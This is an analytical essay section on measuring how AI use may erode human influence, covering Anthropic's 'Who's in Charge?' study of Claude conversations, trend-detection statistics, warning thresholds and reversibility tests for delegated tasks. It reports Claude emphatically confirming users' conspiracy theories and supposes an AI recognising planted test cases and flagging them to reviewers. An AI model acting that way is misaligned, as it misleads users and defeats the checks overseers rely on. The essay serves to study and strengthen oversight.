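The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature, against their real priorities. Or they might understand the situation and know what they value, but have the assistant write a public comment that misstates their view. That comment would also mislead the authorities running the consultation about what a citizen wants.

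A transcript rarely shows someone's true values or what they did next, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, or signs that a conversation could have these effects. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used a small language model to remove those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" would be mild, while handing over many decisions across different parts of life would be severe. Software grouped and summarized similar cases so that no researcher had to read a user's conversation.

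The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which do no harm in themselves but may make it more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for all seven:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
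| *Factor:* vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| *Factor:* attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| *Factor:* reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| *Factor:* treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate would therefore rise if people used Claude less for programming and more for personal advice.

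In severe cases of distorted beliefs, the user typically presented a theory, such as being the target of a conspiracy, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. In cases involving users' actions, Claude often wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives. Users mostly asked for this help and rarely objected to it.

Signs that such effects had actually occurred were rarer. In about 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. The researchers could not confirm what these users had done, but the rates are probably underestimates because the signs appeared only if the user mentioned the effects in the same conversation.

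### How far to trust the rates and the trend

The validation provides only limited evidence that the ratings are accurate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that a person had rated none, mild or moderate. The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Severe cases of treating the AI as an authority appear to be more common than moderate ones, which is odd for a scale of severity. Some of these severe cases may have been role-play, since users in this group addressed Claude as "Master", and the classifier also flagged users who wanted Claude to call them "Master".

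These rates are per conversation, and converting them into numbers of people requires following users over time. If each conversation independently had a 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential to distort beliefs, about 32% of people with 500 conversations a year would encounter it in that time. If it happened repeatedly to the same vulnerable people, the proportion affected could be far smaller and the harm to each person far greater.

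Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers needed a different sample to measure the trend over time. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

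The rise also appeared within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of it, but selection bias might. For example, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have had a reason to rate ordinary conversations, and emotional ones would have made up more of the sample. The increase came at around the time Anthropic released new models but continued gradually for months, so the paper does not attribute it to any one cause. The trend is too weak to support a claim that AI is disempowering more of its users, but it is a good reason to repeat the measurement on a random sample every year.

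User satisfaction would be an even worse indicator. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average where users showed regret over a judgement or an action, but it stayed high where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, and found that it did little to discourage disempowering replies.

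The study covers one company's consumer chatbot, and other assistants and their users may behave differently. Its definition also leaves out how much power people have over outcomes, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as situationally empowered. Similarly, a society could have no distorted conversations even if its citizens' votes and work had stopped mattering. The study is most useful for detecting one route to lost influence, in which people still make the decisions but AI has shaped their reasons.

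### Existing trackers and missing data

*Tracking AI Influence*, one of a few existing public trackers, is a website about gradual disempowerment intended to collect news and indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. Having these in one place is useful, but AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking. If an AI system explains treatment options to patients who previously just followed their doctors' orders, both the system and the patients may gain influence over what happens. A tracker of AI's influence therefore needs separate measures of what people can still change.

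The public version of Anthropic's Economic Index, last updated in June 2026, compares augmented and automated use across American states and hundreds of occupations. It is the more detailed of the two, but it covers only Claude, so if a law firm moved its most automated work to a competitor, the index would show less automation in law. Anthropic also decides what to publish and has changed its methods between editions as its products changed. Other AI companies could make their figures comparable by using the same definitions. *Who's in Charge?* publishes its classification instructions, which makes this easier.

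There is no regular public data on what share of large organizations' major decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without approval, or how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them. Records of the options that AI systems discard before a person sees the shortlist would be just as valuable as these figures, because AI control over which options people consider leaves no other trace. Regulators could require large employers and public agencies to keep such records for a sample of decisions, which would cost much less than logging everything.

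It is also unclear how many supposedly separate decisions come from the same model. An applicant rejected for a loan by one bank can try others, but if 150 of 200 banks rely on the same model to assess loans, all 150 may reject the applicant. A register of which models are used for which important decisions would show this overlap, and auditors could compile it from suppliers' contracts.

The hardest thing to observe is whether people could take a task back from AI. A tax office may have a rule that staff can overrule its AI system at any time, but the rule has little effect if no one remembers how to assess a return. Hospitals practise working without their computers in case of a failure. A tax office could similarly work without its AI system for one day a year and publish how many returns its staff assessed and how many they got right.

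## Deciding when a change in the indicators is a warning

If a tax office practises working without its AI system for a day and can't assess returns, it clearly has a problem. Most indicators are harder to interpret. A drop of half a percentage point in labour's share of income may reflect a lasting decline, a bad year or an error the statistical office will later correct.

### Error margins and end dates

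Charles Feinstein estimated that British real wages rose by 32% up to the middle of the nineteenth century, with a range of 24% to 39%. He calculated the range by grading his sources by reliability and allowing for larger errors where they were weaker.

Suppose the money wage and the price index could each be wrong by 4%. If the errors are unrelated, they will sometimes cancel out, so the combined margin is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7%, and a 32% gain could be anything from just under 25% to just under 40%. If both errors pushed the result the same way, the range would be 22% to 43%.

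Even the wider range excludes the 75% gain in Lindert and Williamson's figures. Margins like Feinstein's account for bad records but not for disagreements about method, and the two sides disagreed mainly about the price index. An analyst should therefore publish a second range that shows the results under other defensible methods.

The choice of dates can matter as much as the quality of the records. When Feinstein moved the end of his comparison by five years, the gain fell to 24%, the bottom of his range. Averaging several years at each end makes a result less sensitive to one unusual year. Publishing the result for every reasonable pair of dates is better still, because it prevents an analyst from picking the most dramatic pair.

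Recent American figures show that the size of a measured decline can depend on the starting quarter and on later data revisions. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series implied that the labour share had fallen by 1.7% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Starting one quarter later would have made the fall 2.7%. By November, revisions had reduced the 1.7% fall to 0.7%, so a monitoring body that raised an alarm in March would have relied on a decline more than twice as large as the revised one.

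### How long a trend takes to detect

Suppose the labour share is falling by 0.3 percentage points a year. This is a realistic pace, since Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives a share of 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in early 2026, a fall of about 0.4 points a year. Suppose also that each year's reading differs from the trend by a random amount, typically 0.6 points, and that one year's error is unrelated to the next. An analyst who fits a straight line through $n$ yearly readings will estimate the trend with a standard error of

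$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the yearly noise of 0.6 points. The expression under the square root measures how widely the years are spread around their midpoint. It grows roughly with the cube of $n$, so each extra year makes the trend estimate considerably more precise.

| Years of data | Standard error, points a year | Trend ÷ standard error | Chance of detecting the trend |
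|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 2.1 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 3.2 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 4.5 | 99% |

Analysts often call a trend real when it exceeds two standard errors, and this trend reaches that size after about six years. But the estimate is as likely to fall below the true trend as above it, so the chance of detection is then only slightly better than even. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) uses 3.3 standard errors for a 90% chance of detection, a size this trend reaches after a little over eight years. The table also assumes the analyst knows the size of the noise. Estimating it from the same few readings adds about another year.

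The American labour share fell by 1.6%, or roughly 0.9 percentage points, over the year to the third quarter of 2026. With yearly noise of 0.6 points, the difference between two readings would typically vary by about 0.85 points even without a trend, so this fall alone would be weak evidence of one. The Bureau's year-on-year figures were negative in all five of the latest quarters, but they cover overlapping periods and should not count as five separate confirmations. The decline since 2000 is much better established than any recent acceleration.

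### Noise that lasts for several years

Economic noise rarely disappears after one year. A recession or a stock market boom can push the labour share in one direction for several years, and a run of low readings looks like a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues, who worked mainly with atmospheric data, found that correlated noise multiplies detection time by about

$$\left(\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}\right)^{1/3}$$

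where $\phi$ is the correlation between one reading and the next. If $\phi$ is 0.5, detection takes 44% longer, so six years become almost nine. If it is 0.8, they become more than twelve. The approximation is rough for such short series, but ignoring the correlation would be worse. With $\phi$ at 0.5, an analyst who assumed independent noise would find a trend in about a quarter of long series that had none, instead of the intended 5%. *Toolkit 11 serial correlation* demonstrates the problem with simulated series of 100 points.

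The correlation is hard to estimate. For one ozone record, Weatherhead and colleagues calculated a detection time of about 14 years. If they had estimated the correlation from only two years of monthly data, the plausible range would have been 9 to 20 years. A new monitoring programme should therefore publish a range of detection times.

Changes in method also delay detection. A new instrument or definition can shift every later reading up or down, and Weatherhead and colleagues found that such shifts can increase the time needed to detect a trend by 50% or more. An AI company could cause a similar shift by changing how it classifies conversations. Running the old and new methods side by side for a year or two would show how much of a jump came from the new method.

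A decade of flat readings is also only weak evidence that an indicator has no long-term trend. Global surface temperature has clearly risen over the long record, but it fell during some stretches of 10 to 15 years, according to the Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis*.

The best way to shorten the wait is to reduce the noise. Halving the noise cuts detection time by about 37%, from six years to a little under four. Averaging four regions instead of following one would halve the noise if the regions' noise were unrelated. But national recessions affect all regions at once, so the real improvement would be smaller.

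### If AI changes the economy faster

The analyst can detect a faster decline sooner, but only after a larger loss. If the share fell by 0.9 points a year instead of 0.3, the analyst would need about three years instead of six to reach two standard errors. But the share would have fallen by 1.8 points between the first and last readings, compared with 1.5 points in the slower case. In general, a decline eight times as fast takes a quarter as long to detect, and the loss by then is twice as large.

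The delay between detection and response does even more harm. If the data arrive a year late and a legislature needs three years to act, the slow decline continues for another 1.2 points before it acts, and the fast one for another 3.6. Publishing data sooner and giving regulators powers they can use immediately would therefore become more valuable as AI adoption sped up.

Waiting for a clear trend is especially risky in the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control may go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. It suggests adapting methods from forecasting and long-term studies, but says researchers first need to define clearly what they are trying to detect.

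Some researchers look for signs that appear before the trend itself, because readings in many systems become more variable and more strongly correlated as a tipping point approaches. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) tested such signals on simulated epidemics, with diagnostic tests that were right 90% of the time. When another disease with rubella-like outbreaks caused a low level of false positives, the best signal could tell an emerging epidemic from a non-emerging one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Business cycles could similarly obscure warning signals in economic indicators. Epidemiologists can check their methods against past outbreaks, but the same check isn't possible for disempowerment by AI because no society has yet been through it.

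### Three futures and what the indicators would show

Even a well-measured trend is useful only if it would look different in different futures. The table compares relative and absolute disempowerment with a future in which people share the gains and keep their influence.

| Indicator | Gains widely shared | People rich but without influence | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Rises | Rises | Rises |
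| Share of tasks that AI does | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Labour share | Probably falls | Falls | Falls |
| Median income, adjusted for the price of necessities | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Rent and energy costs relative to median income | Steady | Steady | Rise |
| Life expectancy and children's growth | Improve | Improve | Worsen after a delay |
| Life satisfaction | Rises | Steady or rises | Falls, but adaptation hides part of it |
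| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Most | Few | Few |
| Effect of public opinion on policy | Steady | Approaches zero | Approaches zero |
| People's ability to take tasks back from AI | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |

The first three rows are the same or nearly the same in every future. The labour share could fall even in the best future if most households owned capital, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. These three indicators show how fast the economy is changing, which is a good reason to measure the others more often, but they can't show which future is arriving.

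The middle rows identify absolute loss, and the last three distinguish prosperity without influence from shared gains. An ordinary recession would also worsen some of the welfare readings, but people would still catch planted errors and be able to change policy. Absolute loss might begin as prosperity without influence, since welfare might not fall until the payments shrank.

Suppose an analyst considers three futures equally likely: gains are widely shared, people are rich but without influence, or people suffer absolute loss. Median income then rises, which the analyst expected with a probability of 90% in either of the first two futures and 10% in the third. The probability of absolute loss falls to 5%, and the other two rise to 47% each. Reviewers then miss most planted errors, which the analyst expected with a probability of 20% if gains are widely shared and 80% in either of the other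 futures. The probability that people are rich but without influence rises to 73%. A rise in GDP would not have changed any of these figures, because it was equally likely in all three futures. The probabilities are invented, but writing them down before the data arrive forces an analyst to decide what each reading would mean.

### Whether people would resist

All three futures could also be too smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In these scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and there is little resistance to slow the process. Workers have resisted new technology before, which is a reason to expect resistance again. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, striking American screenwriters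 demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

The paper describes several other ways events could unfold. People may push back when they feel that a system is taking away their freedom, or they may become attached to AI companions and defend them. The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and already regulate AI differently, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely. Expectations can also change events, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. Jedlička calls the most dramatic version a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

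This is a useful correction, though it somewhat overstates what the earlier work leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, regulation and mandatory human oversight, and believe intervention is still possible. They disagree with Jedlička about whether such resistance would keep working.

The best reason to doubt that public resistance would succeed is that strikes and revolts lose their force once AI can do the work and staff the security forces, however angry people are. The Luddites failed even though British industry still needed workers, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

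*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that citizens can't rely on the state to restrain companies, or on culture to restrain the state, if all three come to need people less at the same time. Differences between countries offer only limited protection. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence may lose power to countries that don't.

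This reply depends on AI becoming able to replace most workers, officials and soldiers. Until then, people keep much of their leverage, so the dispute is partly about timing. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. If people resist early enough, Jedlička could be right about the outcome even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about what would have happened without resistance.

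Protests would be consistent with both Jedlička's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, so counting them would not show which is right. If Jedlička is right, resistance should produce lasting changes in how organizations use AI, and influence indicators should diverge between countries and sometimes recover. Kulveit and colleagues would expect concessions to become smaller or easier to evade as AI improves, and competition to make the indicators converge across countries. An analyst could follow every large strike or campaign over AI, record whether it won an enforceable limit, and check three years later whether the limit still had any effect. A falling success rate would support Kulveit and colleagues' account, especially if it fell fastest where AI had replaced the most labour.

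Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts. That may be true, but it means a quiet decade would not count against the theory. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how much disempowerment people would tolerate, and for how long.

### Thresholds and the cost of being wrong

A monitoring body that decides what counts as a warning after seeing the data can easily explain away bad news or find alarming patterns in noise. Suppose it follows 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is 64%. If the body waits until three indicators cross their thresholds in the same year, the chance of a false warning falls to about 8%. But real indicators often move together, so three warnings with the same cause shouldn't count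 as three separate warnings.

A good threshold specifies both the number that triggers a response and what the response will be. For example, if reviewers at a public agency catch fewer than 70% of planted errors in two tests in a row, the agency must double their time for each case and report to the legislature within a month. For official statistics, the rule should also state whether the first published figure counts or only the revised one. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that thresholds should differ by field, according to how much each depends on public legitimacy and the ability to reverse decisions. They also propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treat the mix of people and AI in decision-making groups as a dimension of AI risk. Researchers don't yet know where the tipping points are, so anyone who sets a threshold today can't be sure it will trigger action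 in time.

That choice depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If $F$ is the cost of acting on a false alarm and $M$ is the cost of ignoring a real one, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose that missing a real loss of control does 20 units of harm, an unnecessary inspection does 1, and an unnecessary ban on an AI system does 30. An inspection is then worthwhile if the probability of a real loss of control is above about 5%, but a ban is worthwhile only if it is above 60%.

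Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. If people have lost control in 10 of 100 government offices, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, it will flag 9 of those 10 offices and also 9 of the other 90, so half of the alarms are false. Given the costs above, the government should inspect all 18 offices and ban nothing until the inspectors report.

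If a loss of influence is permanent, failing to detect it would be very harmful, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. But false alarms also do lasting harm, because officials who have seen several may ignore the next warning. This favours starting with cheap responses, such as an inspection or a larger survey, and saving expensive ones until there is more evidence.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a report that citizens are losing influence leads to a law that restores it, the predicted further loss never happens. The monitoring body should therefore record what people did in response and compare places that acted with places that didn't.

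### When people or AI systems game the indicators

Once money or reputation depends on an indicator, people find ways to improve the number without improving what it measures. If a regulator requires human approval for 90% of decisions, a firm can hire people to click "approve" without reviewing them. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors is harder to game, but reviewers may learn to recognize the errors if the same team writes them every year. An AI system might also recognize test cases and flag them for the reviewers, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

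Regulators can make the indicators harder to game by changing the test cases, choosing dates at random and keeping some checks confidential. They can also pair indicators that are difficult to improve together. For example, a firm can raise its approval rate by hurrying its reviewers, but the reviewers will then probably catch fewer planted errors.

An indicator can change what it measures even when nobody cheats. If a widely reported index shows that AI is replacing translators, students may avoid the profession and employers may stop training them. The number of translators would then fall partly because of the index. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing enrolment just before and just after each release of the index.

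AI systems increasingly help to produce the statistics as well. *Who's in Charge?*, for example, used Claude to rate Claude's own conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, the share showing at least moderate vulnerability rose to about 4% by November 2025, the steepest rise of the four amplifying factors. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them also increased from June. These findings are useful, but a model might miss behaviour that it would classify as normal in its own answers. As with army recruits' heights, a constant error would affect only the level, but the trend could also be wrong if a new model took over the rating or if the conversations shifted towards behaviour that the model misses.

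Statistical offices face a similar problem if they use AI to assign occupations or fill in missing answers. Each year, people should classify a random sample of records by hand without seeing the AI's labels. With 1,000 records, a rise in the AI's error rate from 5% to 8% would probably be detectable. Rare events need a different sample, because 1,000 random conversations would often contain no cases of, for example, severe potential for distorted beliefs. For these, the checkers should read many of the conversations the AI flagged and a large random sample of those it didn't.

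Using a second AI system as the checker is cheaper but less independent, because models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions may also come to depend on more AI. Keeping the original records, and some people who can interpret them without AI, would make it possible to detect mistakes that both systems share.

### Testing whether people could take a task back

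A reversibility test checks whether people could resume a task they have delegated to AI. Unlike ordinary indicators, it helps show whether a loss of influence is permanent in the sense that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess their ability to resume delegated tasks, and that they maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation needed to do so.

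A mathematical model of a person taking advice from an AI system helps to clarify what the test should compare. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment as

$$Dis_t = V_{u_0}^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_t^{\text{beh}}\right]$$

The first term is what the person could have achieved at the start without the adviser. The second is the expected value of the outcome once the person has been responding to its advice. Both are judged by the goals the person had at the start.

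Suppose a doctor diagnosed 80% of cases correctly before using AI and now gets 90% right with it. A simplified version of the formula subtracts the new accuracy from the old, giving 80 − 90 = −10, which counts as a gain. But if the doctor would now get only 60% right alone, the AI's help masks a 20-point loss of ability. In the model, what a person can still secure by their own choices is a separate quantity, and a reversibility test should measure that one.

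Suppose a tax office has 200 staff who use AI to assess 10,000 returns a week. It could run a test lasting four weeks:

1. Set the pass mark in advance, such as 60% of normal output by the fourth week, with no more errors than before the office adopted AI.
2. Choose 40 staff at random on an unannounced date and switch off all their AI tools, including search and scheduling.
3. Give them new returns mixed with old ones that experts have already assessed by hand. The AI system also processes the new returns, out of sight, so that no taxpayer suffers from the test.
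4. Change a tax rule halfway through and see whether the staff can apply it. This tests whether people could change what the office does, as well as keep it running.
5. Record who had the authority to switch off the AI and how long it took to carry out the order.

The 40 staff would normally handle 2,000 returns a week. If they manage 300 in the first week and 500 in the fourth, they have improved with practice but still failed the test, because they have reached only 25% of normal output. At 12.5 returns per person per week, the office would need 800 staff to do all the work without AI. If hiring and training another 600 people would take two years, the task is reversible only if the country can wait that long for its tax returns to be processed. The time needed to restore the service is therefore more informative than a pass or fail.

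A test of how well one office works without AI could overstate how well a whole government would manage. Ten agencies might each plan to rehire the same retired specialists, so a national exercise should check whether all their plans could work at once. A private firm that could work without AI might still go bankrupt if its competitors kept using it, so its test should record the cost of working by hand and whether the firm could survive it.

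How often to repeat the test depends on how quickly people lose skills they don't use. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, which would halve it in about eight years. It also tries rates from 3% to 15%, which would halve it in 23 years or in just over four. One study it cites for the 8% figure reportedly found that people relying on AI lost 10–15% of their skill a month, and at 10% a month half would be gone in under seven months. Because these estimates differ so much, a yearly test is a sensible start, and the first few results would show whether to test more often.

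The office could also slow the loss by permanently assigning 5% of returns to people working without AI. They would stay in practice, and the office could continuously check the AI system's results against theirs. At the speed reached in the test, those 500 returns a week would occupy 40 people, a fifth of the staff. Managers under pressure to cut costs would probably want to end the arrangement, so it might need legal protection.
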